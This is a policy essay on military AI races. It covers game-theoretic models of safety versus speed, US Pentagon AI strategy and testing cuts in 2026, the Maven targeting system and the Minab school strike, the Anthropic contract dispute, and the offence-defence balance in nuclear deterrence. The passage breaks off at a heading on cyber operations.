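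Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness, *m*. In the simulation, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge makes the race safer when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above that. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.8, a leader 0.4 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5, and a state with no lead chooses zero.

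The paper uses the missile and space races as illustrations. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", but gave no proof. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the country built missiles in a hurry. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Sputnik, by contrast, publicly showed that the Americans were slightly behind in a close race, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to a satellite programme that he had been content to let run late. The four cases were chosen to fit the four boxes of a table, so they are a weak test, but the missile race does show a state taking risks because it misjudged its rival's progress.

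In the model, states are safest when they know neither each other's capability nor their own, because none of them can tell whether cutting corners would help. I expect undertested AI to make many ministries less cautious, even though a state that has barely tried its software also doesn't know its own capability. The model's states know that they are ignorant, but an official who has seen a successful demonstration may not realise it.

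In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. That assumption suits a single breakthrough better than warning networks, where a false alarm in B's system can kill people in A whichever state won the race. When Emery-Xu and colleagues make the risk of disaster depend on the loser's safety as well, the race becomes more dangerous, because part of the benefit of each state's care goes to its rival and each has less reason to be careful.

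### Laggards, and what safer technology does to behaviour

According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a state that is close behind a bitter enemy will neglect safety and risk deploying a technology before it has learned how to limit the dangers. If the competitors are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state will not deploy a risky technology unless it catches up.

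Once a capable and hostile laggard catches up, it no longer needs to gamble on untested AI, so the shared risk falls. A leader that works hard to keep such a rival just behind it may therefore be holding that rival in the most dangerous position. This does not apply to weak laggards, which would not have gambled anyway.

In the same model, when states are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer may lead states to use them more boldly. This effect, which economists call risk compensation, can offset or even reverse the gain in safety. If better tests halve the chance of a serious error in each job that A gives to its AI, but A then uses the AI for three jobs instead of one, the expected number of serious errors rises by half. A's eighteen months of trials could therefore improve the software without making the world safer, if their success persuades A to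 use the software for more jobs.

### Do newer models agree?

In ordinary investment theory, a firm should usually wait when uncertainty is high and its decision cannot be undone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this advice fails in a race to AGI because a catastrophe would hit both competitors. A competitor choosing between going first and letting its rival go first faces the same potential catastrophe either way, so its choice depends on the fear of being beaten.

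The danger cancels out of a state's decision only if there is a single danger that arises whichever state deploys first. With strategic systems, each deployment may add its own risk. Suppose each untested warning system has a 2% chance per year of starting a war, and B will deploy regardless. A then faces a 2% annual risk if it waits and nearly 4% if it deploys too. A can leave B's contribution out of its decision because it is the same either way, but it still has to count the risk its own system adds.

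*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a contest in which each player decides how far to loosen the restraints on its technology, and the chance of catastrophe depends only on the player that loosens them most. A player that is stricter than its rival therefore reduces its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, all players choose the same level of restraint, and the player that cares most about winning determines what that level can be. A cautious government in this model ends up as reckless as its least cautious rival.

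Competitors may risk a catastrophe even for a much smaller prize. In Polborn's example, the benefit of winning is a tenth of the harm from the catastrophe, and risk rises steadily as restraint falls. With two players and a moderately decisive contest, where a technology 10% stronger wins 57% of the time, the formula gives a catastrophe risk of about 7%. If the contest is so decisive that a 10% advantage wins 95% of the time, the risk is about 42%. The risk is highest with two players, because a small advantage is more likely to beat one rival than several. With five players, the two figures fall to about 4% and 32%.

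These are the safest equilibria available. Complete recklessness by everyone is always an equilibrium too, because one side's restraint adds no safety once the other has abandoned it. Rivals that expect the worst of each other may well settle on that outcome, although Polborn mentions the view that players will naturally settle on the best outcome they can sustain. Distrust therefore helps determine whether a race becomes as safe as enmity and decisiveness allow.

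The claim that two rivals are worse than five is less certain. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. It finds that more competitors create more danger, because when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. In a large enough market, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Governments do not share a fixed pool of money, so it is hard to say which model better describes, for example, the United States, Russia and China. The models agree more closely on the effect of a small lead. Polborn finds, as Emery-Xu and colleagues generally do, that competitors give up more safety when a small lead matters more.

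### Do people behave as the models predict?

The most direct experiment so far gives a mixed answer. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online, paired them up and told them that each was a company developing a technology. In every round both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and brought a higher immediate payment. The game ran for at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of stopping after each one. The player who had gone further won a prize, but a winner who had played Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the task. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

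The researchers registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%. A separate measure of players' taste for risk also did not predict how they played.

The findings about races came from later, exploratory analysis. In the main regressions, which cover 338 participants, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were roughly 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. Players who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead.

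The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Race position had a statistically significant effect in the fullest regression (p = 0.048), but not when the researchers left out each player's first move (p = 0.11). The effect applied to rounds after both players had chosen Safe, and it largely disappeared or reversed after a player's own Unsafe move. The evidence for the opponent's influence is stronger, although that effect fell just short of significance in the analysis the researchers had planned in advance (p = 0.057).

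We could infer little about governments even from a firm result. A setback in this game hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a false missile warning in A could kill people in B, and people in A could die because of B's software however carefully A had tested its own. This shared danger gives each state less reason to be careful, because its own care protects it less, but the scale of the possible loss gives it more reason. A game in which players endanger only themselves cannot show which effect would be stronger. The participants were also individuals playing alone for small sums, with no generals, test agencies or legislatures to overrule them.

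The experiment also had no comparison group without a rival, so there is no way to tell how much of the Unsafe play competition caused. Players saw each other's moves after every round, so they were reacting to what an opponent had done, whereas a state that deploys early out of distrust is reacting to what it thinks a rival may do in secret.

### Would a military really skip the tests?

The models are based on the assumptions that safety slows a state down and that its government will trade safety for speed if the incentives are right. People who know armed forces have reasons to doubt both assumptions.

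Commanders want weapons that work, and their own troops are the first to suffer when one fails. Scharre accepts this in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, noting that military specifications often make equipment tougher than its commercial equivalent but sacrifice some performance. But armed forces also tolerate accidents. More than 5,000 American servicemembers died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020. The US submarine service has strict safety procedures and an extremely low accident rate, and one hopes that the people in charge of nuclear warning are closer to that standard of safety than to the average unit's.

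Rushing out a system that fails also seems foolish, since an unreliable system wins nothing. The assurance game can account for this objection. Suppose A is certain that B has deployed. A gets 0 if it keeps testing, 1 if it deploys a system that works, and −1 if it deploys one that fails, because a bad system is worse than none. If the system works with probability *r*, the expected value of deploying is *r* − (1 − *r*), which is positive only if *r* exceeds 1/2. Even a state that completely distrusts its rival should therefore keep testing a system that is more likely to fail than work.

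If enmity rises as before, A's payoff is −3 when it is left behind and −4 when it is left behind with a faulty system. Deploying now is then the better choice if *r* − 4(1 − *r*) > −3, or *r* > 0.2. A frightened government may therefore be reasonable to deploy software that will probably fail. A also has to guess *r*, because it hasn't finished the tests that would have established it. Scharre warns that organisations under pressure can distort their own view of the risks, as NASA did before it lost the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986.

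The objection that self-interest will stop militaries from deploying unreliable systems is strongest for faults that show up in daily use. A drone that flies into trees embarrasses its commander within a week. But a warning system that misreads one rare combination of sunlight, cloud and sensor noise may look excellent for years, and its owner would suffer only part of the harm if it failed. Self-interest protects a military much less well against rare faults like this, which matter most in a strategic system.

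Scharre disputes the last objection, that armed forces adopt new technology too slowly to race each other. He argues that adoption has many stages, from research and prototypes to production, testing and fielding, and that a military can move slowly through some and rush others, as the Pentagon did with the F-35. In his words, a sluggish bureaucracy is "no defense against shoddy testing and premature fielding". Early delays may even make the problem worse, because they leave less time before the promised date for full operational trials, which come late in a programme.

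Scharre calls the danger a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which militaries field accident-prone AI because each wants to be ahead of its competitors. In 2021, he considered spending on military AI far too small for an arms race in the strict sense. But he thinks the perception of a race could be enough to make militaries neglect safety, and he advises governments to stop announcing one.

In his best-documented example of skipped tests, however, the pressure came from a funding deadline rather than a foreign rival. The V-22 Osprey's programme manager said that "meeting a funding deadline was more important" than doing every test they could. A military that deploys AI before it has finished testing may be afraid of a rival, or it may be late and short of money, and an observer can't tell which from the missing tests alone.

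## Are states deploying undertested AI now, and is distrust the reason?

The V-22's programme manager admitted that a funding deadline had taken priority over the tests. Officials are rarely that frank, so outsiders usually have to infer why a military deployed a system early. They can look at what it has in service or on order, what it has disclosed about testing, and whether its leaders name a rival as the reason to hurry. The United States publishes far more on these points than China or Russia does, so American haste tends to look exceptional whether or not it is.

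### The American order to hurry

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent commanders and senior officials an AI strategy from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He wrote that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future" and that "speed wins". He told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

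He did not define alignment. In AI research it usually means that a system pursues what its designers and users want. A well-aligned model can still misread a radar image, so the sentence does not strictly tell anyone to accept unreliable software. His practical orders matter more:

- Officials must arrange with AI companies to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, and must make this a primary criterion when they buy models.
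- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement that does not come from a statute.
- Seven "pace-setting projects" had six months to give a first demonstration. One of them develops AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.

Hegseth also listed test and evaluation, along with data sharing, security approvals, contracting and hiring, in a passage about eliminating "blockers". He may have meant that testing blocks deployment, or that the department should remove whatever blocks testing. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which favours the first reading. Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth spoke of "barriers to" the same activities in a January speech at SpaceX, which fits the second reading a little better. On either reading,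 he wanted testing to take less time.

Under the strategy, the board still cannot waive the operational and live-fire tests that Congress requires by law. Hegseth did not cancel or mention Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons, but the board could presumably waive parts of it because it is not a statute. The 30-day rule requires the department to be able to deploy a new model quickly, but a commander might still choose to wait. Thirty days is enough for automated benchmarks, a security check, and perhaps a short trial of software that drafts documents. It is much too short to test a targeting aid in varied conditions with ordinary crews, and each update makes some of the earlier results out of date.

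Hegseth's choice of measurements may matter as much as his deadlines. He ordered officials to track how fast they deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, and to base future funding mainly on the last two. He did not ask them to count errors. A system that failed conspicuously would presumably score badly on mission effect, but programme managers have little incentive under these rules to look for rare faults.

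### What has happened to testing since

President Trump was more cautious on 5 June. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he told agencies to supply the most advanced models "without delay", but also required military and intelligence AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum sets a demanding standard for robustness, which includes keeping up performance outside the conditions a system was built for. Trump gave officials 120 days to submit standard test methods and called for an AI test range if Congress funds it. Officials have to publish the methods only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never learn how strict they are.

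In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz differ over how much to expect from the memorandum. Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks it requires speed and safeguards together. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change from the Biden memorandum it replaced, and a gap between what it says and what people believe the administration will do.

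Some officials have tightened the rules. Pentagon guidance that took effect in September treats AI-written code as unverified, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security.

The Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, was shrinking well before the January strategy. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, though only 82 civilians and 12 military staff actually worked there. The office had 265 programmes on its oversight list in fiscal 2024 and 173 a year later. Some left the list for ordinary reasons, such as finished tests or cancelled programmes. But in February 2026 the office was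 overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route for buying weapons, and staff feared that the armed services could use that route to avoid legally required tests.

The effect on strategic systems is mixed. The reorganisation abolished the directorate that covered missile defence and space. According to GAO, it also created a new area for space and strategic warfare, and the new cyber and space units gained staff faster than most of the office. GAO concluded that the cuts raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults, but it did not identify any case of this.

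Hegseth's stated reasons for halving the Pentagon's testing office had little to do with any foreign state. Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) quotes him on "redundant, non-essential" functions that slowed deployment, and reports an expected saving of more than $300 million a year. In November 2025 he said of the wider policy, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He meant that the Pentagon should accept more failed purchases so that troops spend less time without equipment they need.

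Fear of rivals did affect what the office publishes. In 2026 it removed its annual reports from its public website. A defence official explained that foreign adversaries could use AI to compile a profile of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The worry is reasonable, but removing the reports also leaves rivals with less evidence of careful American testing, which might have reassured them.

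### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic was more about who controls a model than how well it was tested, but it is relevant here because it forced the Pentagon to replace a model during a war.

Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to be able to use its model, Claude, for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 3 March 2026 Hegseth formally found Claude to be a "significant supply chain risk", and the department's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days.

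Two courts reached different results because they applied different laws. In August a federal judge in California set aside one designation because the statute behind it requires sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and Anthropic had only enforced limits in good faith. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The statute in that case covers anyone who manipulates a product, and the majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever the motive. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that Anthropic maintains the designation was retaliation for its speech about AI safety. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing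 Bid*).

Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that by September about 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work, including all the work on its main targeting system, had moved from Anthropic's models to other companies'. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him saying that users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. Users' impressions are useful but a poor substitute for an error rate. In May the department had announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks. In July Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that it had not told Congress or the public what testing it had done (MeriTalk, *Warren Seeks AI Contract Details From Pentagon, Tech Firms*). The testers may have done their work well, but they had a political deadline that came from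 a domestic dispute.

Michael also argued that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because its maker might have fallen behind. Using several models protects the military from depending on a single supplier, but it also gives testers more models to test.

### Maven and the school at Minab

The targeting system is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It merges more than 150 kinds of data, from satellite images to intercepted signals, and helps staff choose and rank targets. The Pentagon knew some of Maven's limits. The system identifies objects correctly roughly 60% of the time, according to Pentagon data reported in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026).

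The United States used Maven when it went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In earlier conflicts, staff had taken hours to prepare lists of proposed targets. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites people involved in a Pentagon inquiry who said Maven did much of that work in minutes this time. On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children.

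The officials from the inquiry, who spoke anonymously, describe a series of failures. American databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although satellite images had shown a separate school there for years. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the attack, expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Hegseth had also cut the teams that work to prevent civilian harm. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and no such team reviewed the site.

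Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data or for spotting faults in it, and says there is no evidence that its software was to blame for the Minab school strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that humans kept final authority over what to strike, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026). United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, and judged that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". Iranian embassies have called for those responsible to be punished. The American government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump said in July that nobody would ever be able to say what happened. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human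 Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

If the officials are right, people mistook the school for a barracks years earlier, and Maven passed on their mistake. Militaries made such errors before they had AI. By the American account, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because of an outdated database. AI may have added speed and misplaced confidence, because staff relied on a check that the software did not perform. Operational tests with real crews are meant to find such misunderstandings. Maven was undertested if nobody had tested whether its users knew what it checked, but if somebody had and commanders went ahead anyway, more testing would not have saved the school.

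The strike provides little evidence about distrust between rivals in AI. Time was short because the war plan was to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond.

Another incident involved China, a nuclear-armed state. During the Iran war, an American analyst asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship's cargo and got the false answer that it included parts for nuclear weapons. The analyst put this into a formal report, and aircraft were already in the air when officials traced the claim to AI and called off the boarding. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* takes the story from CNN, whose sources said similar errors had happened before and the services had no joint standard for catching them. Three senior Democratic senators have asked inspectors general to investigate both this case and Minab.

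### China

The Chinese government has been fairly open in official documents about its fear of falling behind. Its 2019 defence white paper warned of technological surprise and said that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) still lagged far behind the world's leading militaries. In 2021 China submitted a position paper on military AI to the United Nations, urging major powers not to use the technology to seek absolute military advantage. Both documents fit a state that thinks it is behind, since such a state has reason to hurry and also to ask the leader to slow down.

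It is harder to tell what the PLA has put into service. Saalman's evidence on Chinese early warning came from technical and media reports. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*, a study of generative AI in Chinese military intelligence, uses PLA articles, academic papers, patents and purchasing records, and cautions that these do not necessarily represent official policy. A patent is evidence that somebody designed a system, and a purchasing record is evidence that somebody wanted one, but neither shows how long anyone tested it or whether officers rely on it.

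Companies' claims need even more care. Jing'an, a Chinese firm, said it had used large amounts of ship and flight data to locate more than 100 American warships in early 2026, and that it had earlier tracked B-52 strategic bombers. It later deleted a recording it had posted. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that American officials doubt Chinese firms can penetrate stealth communications but still worry about the growth of such companies. If Jing'an's tracking worked, it would matter to nuclear planners because B-52s can carry nuclear weapons, but the firm has a product to advertise and its posts are not test results.

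Trump was less tentative in his June memorandum, which stated that America's competitors were using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". He named no country and gave no example. He may have had secret evidence, and the accusation may be correct, but the public documents are not enough to tell. China showed at least one sign of caution in November 2024, when it agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of the use of nuclear weapons.

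### Russia and Ukraine

President Putin told students in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. The next year he gave his clearest statement of motive for a strategic system, when he unveiled the Poseidon drone and several other weapons as a response to America's withdrawal from the treaty limiting missile defences. This was an explicit statement of fear of a rival, but Russia feared American interceptors, not American AI. In October 2025 Putin announced that Poseidon had run on its nuclear power unit in a successful test. A propulsion test does not show how the drone's software would behave after days in the ocean with no link to its operators.

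Russia has sometimes accepted ordinary weapons soon after poor trials. In 2018 Russian researchers reported that the Uran-9, an armed ground vehicle, had repeatedly lost contact with its operators in Syria. The army took it into service the following year. The Uran-9 is mostly remote-controlled, and engineers may have fixed the fault by then, so this case is only indirect evidence about how Russia treats AI.

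Both armies in the Ukraine war have a reason to deploy AI quickly that is unrelated to an AI race. Radio jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, and software that can finish the attack alone is one solution. Combat is also a harsh test of this software. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because the enemy camouflages them. As a result, his company has repeatedly had to decide how much to rely on AI. Deploying early has brought quick feedback, which seems to have made at least one manufacturer more cautious.

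### How much of this is nuclear?

Hegseth's January strategy names no nuclear system, which fits Scharre and Depp's judgement that nuclear AI was a low priority at the Pentagon. But Scharre and Depp told War on the Rocks that the Pentagon is still bringing AI into the cybersecurity of nuclear command networks. The strategy could also cover nuclear work in its classified annex or in one of its seven projects, which has the vague aim of turning deterrence from "static postures" into "dynamic pressure".

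The known uses of AI in nuclear forces are mostly peripheral: defending networks, processing sensor data and steering a few unusual weapons such as Poseidon. (Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand" system that Russia inherited, is a separate and much older case.) The best evidence that states are deploying AI hastily comes from conventional military uses.

The two are barely separate, however. A president in a crisis would receive intelligence from analysts who now use the same commercial models as everyone else, and the report on the Chinese ship looked like any other when it reached commanders.

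Missile defence is a more direct concern. The United States is building Golden Dome, a national missile shield that officials expect to cost about $175 billion over three years, while the US test office has lost staff. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that opposes the project, predicts that its space-based interceptors will do badly in realistic tests. An independent test office would normally check this.

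### The accelerators' case

Hegseth told his SpaceX audience that the department would now treat barriers as "operational risks", which is the central argument for speed. Troops can also die because a test kept a useful system from them, although nobody investigates those deaths as a failure of testing. One official told Vincent that Claude did in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government computers. A difference that large could decide battles if a rival's staff had the better tools.

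Newer models are also often more reliable than the ones they replace. Suppose the current model makes a serious mistake in 10 of every 100 intelligence summaries and a new one in only 5. If analysts write 1,000 summaries a month, keeping the current model in use during a six-month trial of the new one leads to 300 extra serious mistakes. Hegseth can fairly blame caution for them. Palantir's response to the Minab strike fits the same argument. It added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and these have already caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work.

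The calculation assumes that the new model is better at this particular job, and a test would establish whether it is. For a task that comes up 1,000 times a month, a few weeks of side-by-side comparison should be enough to check, so a target of about 30 days is defensible. Such a target is much harder to defend for missile warning, because the comparison would include no real attacks. The fault in Maven was fixed quickly, but only after it had contributed to more than 150 deaths.

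### Is distrust the reason?

American leaders certainly cite rivals. Hegseth wrote of an "AI arms race". The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, warns that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. (The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.)

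Wanting to beat a rival is different from doubting that it will show restraint. Hegseth claimed that the United States already had a lead and should build on it. Nothing in the strategy suggests that he considered whether China would refuse to test if America tested first. In the terms of the assurance game, he wrote as though deploying alone were the best outcome, in which case trust would make no difference. Trump's remark about competitors who neglect human oversight is much closer to distrust, but he made it to explain why America should speed up and did not ask what might persuade those competitors to slow down.

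Motives other than distrust explain much of what the Pentagon has done. One is saving labour, which would appeal to it even without any fear of China. According to Fortune (2026), Michael has said that AI can draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. Domestic politics is another motive. Hegseth's strategy attacks diversity policies, and Trump's memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy". Industry also has influence. Several former senior officers work for Palantir, some of them with high-level security clearances at Central Command's headquarters. But the Pentagon gave up Anthropic's models rather than accept the company's terms, which suggests that its suppliers do not control it.

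Fear of a rival alone also does not easily explain the pattern of deployment. If fear were the main cause of the haste, the Pentagon should be hurrying most on nuclear warning and command, where falling behind would do the most harm. Instead, it is giving chatbots to three million staff and moving slowly on nuclear systems. Officials may fear a nuclear error more than falling behind, or they may trust their submarines to survive whatever China builds. Rivalry probably explains the general urgency and gives officials an argument that is hard to oppose, while budgets, wars and politics determine which tests get cut.

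The haste can make rivals more distrustful even if it began for other reasons. Planners in Beijing or Moscow can read Hegseth's strategy, and will probably conclude that America is less likely to finish testing than they had thought. The Pentagon's slower pace with nuclear systems ought to reassure them, but they have few ways to observe it.

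## Does untested AI favour the attacker or the defender?

Foreign planners who conclude that America is cutting its tests short still have to work out what the untested systems could do to them. Software that makes attack easier would worry them much more than software that mainly helps a state to protect itself. Political scientists use the term "offence-defence balance" for how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending, at equal cost.

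Jervis divided the offence-defence balance into two questions. The first is whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to attack or to wait and defend. The answers can differ. For example, cheap attack drones might force a rival to spend heavily on defence without giving either side much reason to strike first.

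### Can anyone measure the balance?

Many scholars doubt that the balance between attack and defence can be measured. A tank can take ground or hold it, and how well it does either depends on terrain, training and what its government wants to achieve. Only war fully tests the balance, but leaders have to judge it before a war starts. AI makes this harder because, as Rendall and colleagues observe, nobody can count it as they count planes or missiles, and assessments of what it can do are imprecise and frequently wrong. Rival governments are therefore likely to disagree about who is ahead.

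The labels "attacker" and "defender" are also hard to apply to nuclear weapons. Deterrence relies on retaliation, so missiles aimed at a rival's cities serve defence if they can survive a first strike. Missile defences over a state's own cities may serve attack, because they weaken the rival's retaliation. AI therefore favours the attacker if it threatens the other side's ability to retaliate, and the defender if it protects that ability.

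*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. States do best when defence has a large advantage, because they need few arms to deter an attack. Most writers assume that states become worse off as attack becomes easier, but in this model their welfare falls and later rises again, so they are worst off somewhere in the middle. Nuclear powers with secure second-strike forces are probably already close to the point where defence has a large advantage, so a modest shift towards attack would still make them worse off.

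### When does it pay to strike first?

Jervis's question about timing has a simple numerical form. Suppose a war would cost state A 60 if A struck first and 100 if B did, and that peace costs nothing. If A puts the chance of an attack by B at *p*, striking costs 60 for certain and waiting costs 100*p* on average. Striking is cheaper only if

100*p* > 60

so A gains by striking only when it thinks an attack is more than 60% likely.

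Now suppose AI finds most of B's missiles, so that A would lose only 20 by striking first. The threshold falls to 20%. A government that put the chance of attack at 30% would have waited before, but would now do better to strike, although B has done nothing new. AI that protects A's own forces has the opposite effect. If it cut A's loss from being struck from 100 to 75, and A would still lose 60 by striking first, the threshold would rise to 80%.

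Real leaders may refuse to start a nuclear war at any odds, and a loss scored at 20 might still mean losing several cities. But the calculation shows why it matters whether each use of AI reduces the losses a state expects from striking first or makes waiting safer.

### Finding missiles and submarines

Mobile launchers survive by moving and submarines by hiding. People worry that AI could help find them, because it can search far more images and sound recordings than human analysts can.

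Finding a launcher is harder than recognising one, though. If a country hides 100 launchers among 9,900 lorries of similar size, software that labels 99% of each correctly will flag 99 launchers and 99 lorries, so the attacker needs twice as many warheads as there are real targets on the list. A thousand decoys that fooled the software half the time would add 500 false targets. The attacker also has to track the launchers, because one moving at 40 kilometres an hour could be 20 kilometres away by the end of a missile's half-hour flight.

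An attacker can reply by combining sensors, because a decoy that looks right on radar may give off the wrong heat. The attacker may also be able to improve its software faster than the defender can replace its forces. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the US Navy's Columbia-class submarine. Formal construction of the first one began in 2020, the builders should finish in 2031, and the navy plans to use the class until late in the century. Even modest changes to nuclear warheads typically take a decade, and engineers could retrain a detection model many times in that time.

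But a navy can change its patrol areas, tactics and decoys without building a new submarine. Fearon's confidence in countermeasures rests on options like these. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former American officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire discuss AI that makes the oceans transparent as a future possibility. McGuire also says that AI will be "hugely beneficial" to early warning, which helps the defender. Today an attacker seems more likely to succeed against a small force of mobile launchers than against submarines.

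### Missile defence

A missile shield can be more useful to a state that strikes first than to one that is attacked first. Suppose state A's interceptors each have an 80% chance of stopping a warhead, and state B has 100 missiles with one warhead apiece. If B launches them all, about 20 get through, so the shield hardly protects A. But if A strikes first and destroys 90 of the missiles, B has only 10 left to launch. On average two of those get through, and there is an 11% chance that none does. If A destroys 99, the chance that none gets through is 80%.

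A shield too weak to stop a full attack could therefore be useful to a state that has already struck. This gives China and Russia a reason to object to Golden Dome, the planned American shield, even if they expect some missiles to get through. AI that made the interceptors better at telling warheads from decoys would strengthen the objection.

Rivals can also build weapons that avoid missile defences. One is a fractional orbital bombardment system, which puts a warhead into low orbit and brings it down before it completes a full orbit. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026) explains that such a warhead could approach the United States from a direction that US early-warning radars do not cover, and stay out of range of the interceptors in Alaska. If the weapon gets past missile defences more reliably than ordinary missiles do, it should strengthen deterrence by making its owner more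 confident that it can retaliate.

The same weapon could also kill leaders and destroy command centres early in a crisis. At an altitude of 120 kilometres, a ground radar might detect the warhead from only about 1,000 kilometres away, compared with 4,000 to 5,000 for a typical long-range missile. At orbital speed, nearly 8 kilometres a second, the warhead would cover 1,000 kilometres in roughly two minutes, though infrared satellites could still detect the launch. An AI-assisted shield could therefore leave its owner with less warning and a stronger reason to automate its response.

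Russia's nuclear-powered cruise missile, Burevestnik, is another attempt to get round American defences. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) reports that experts do not expect Russia to lose its ability to retaliate soon, even though American missile defences are growing. The evidence so far is that missile defence has made rivals buy new weapons without taking away their deterrent.

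### Drone swarms

Jervis's question about money also applies to drones. If an attack drone costs $20,000 and the missile that stops it costs $1 million, the defender spends $50 for each dollar the attacker spends. If a small AI-guided interceptor can stop it for $5,000, the defender spends 25 cents. These prices are illustrative, but they show how the same technology can reverse the balance within a few years. Software that coordinates a group of drones, called a swarm, can also help either side.

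Drone swarms mainly threaten the parts of a nuclear force that stay in known places, such as bombers on airfields, radars and communications sites. In June 2025 Ukraine damaged Russian bombers of types that can carry nuclear weapons, using small drones that its agents had smuggled into Russia in lorries. Such drones cannot reach submarines at sea.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that autonomous weapons could attack nuclear infrastructure and prompt nuclear retaliation, and says India launched such an attack in its 2025 war with Pakistan. Neither Pakistan nor Russia responded with nuclear weapons. States can evidently tolerate some damage to nuclear-related sites, at least when most of their deterrent is intact. A swarm that threatened to disable an entire small arsenal would test that tolerance much more severely.

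### Cyber operations

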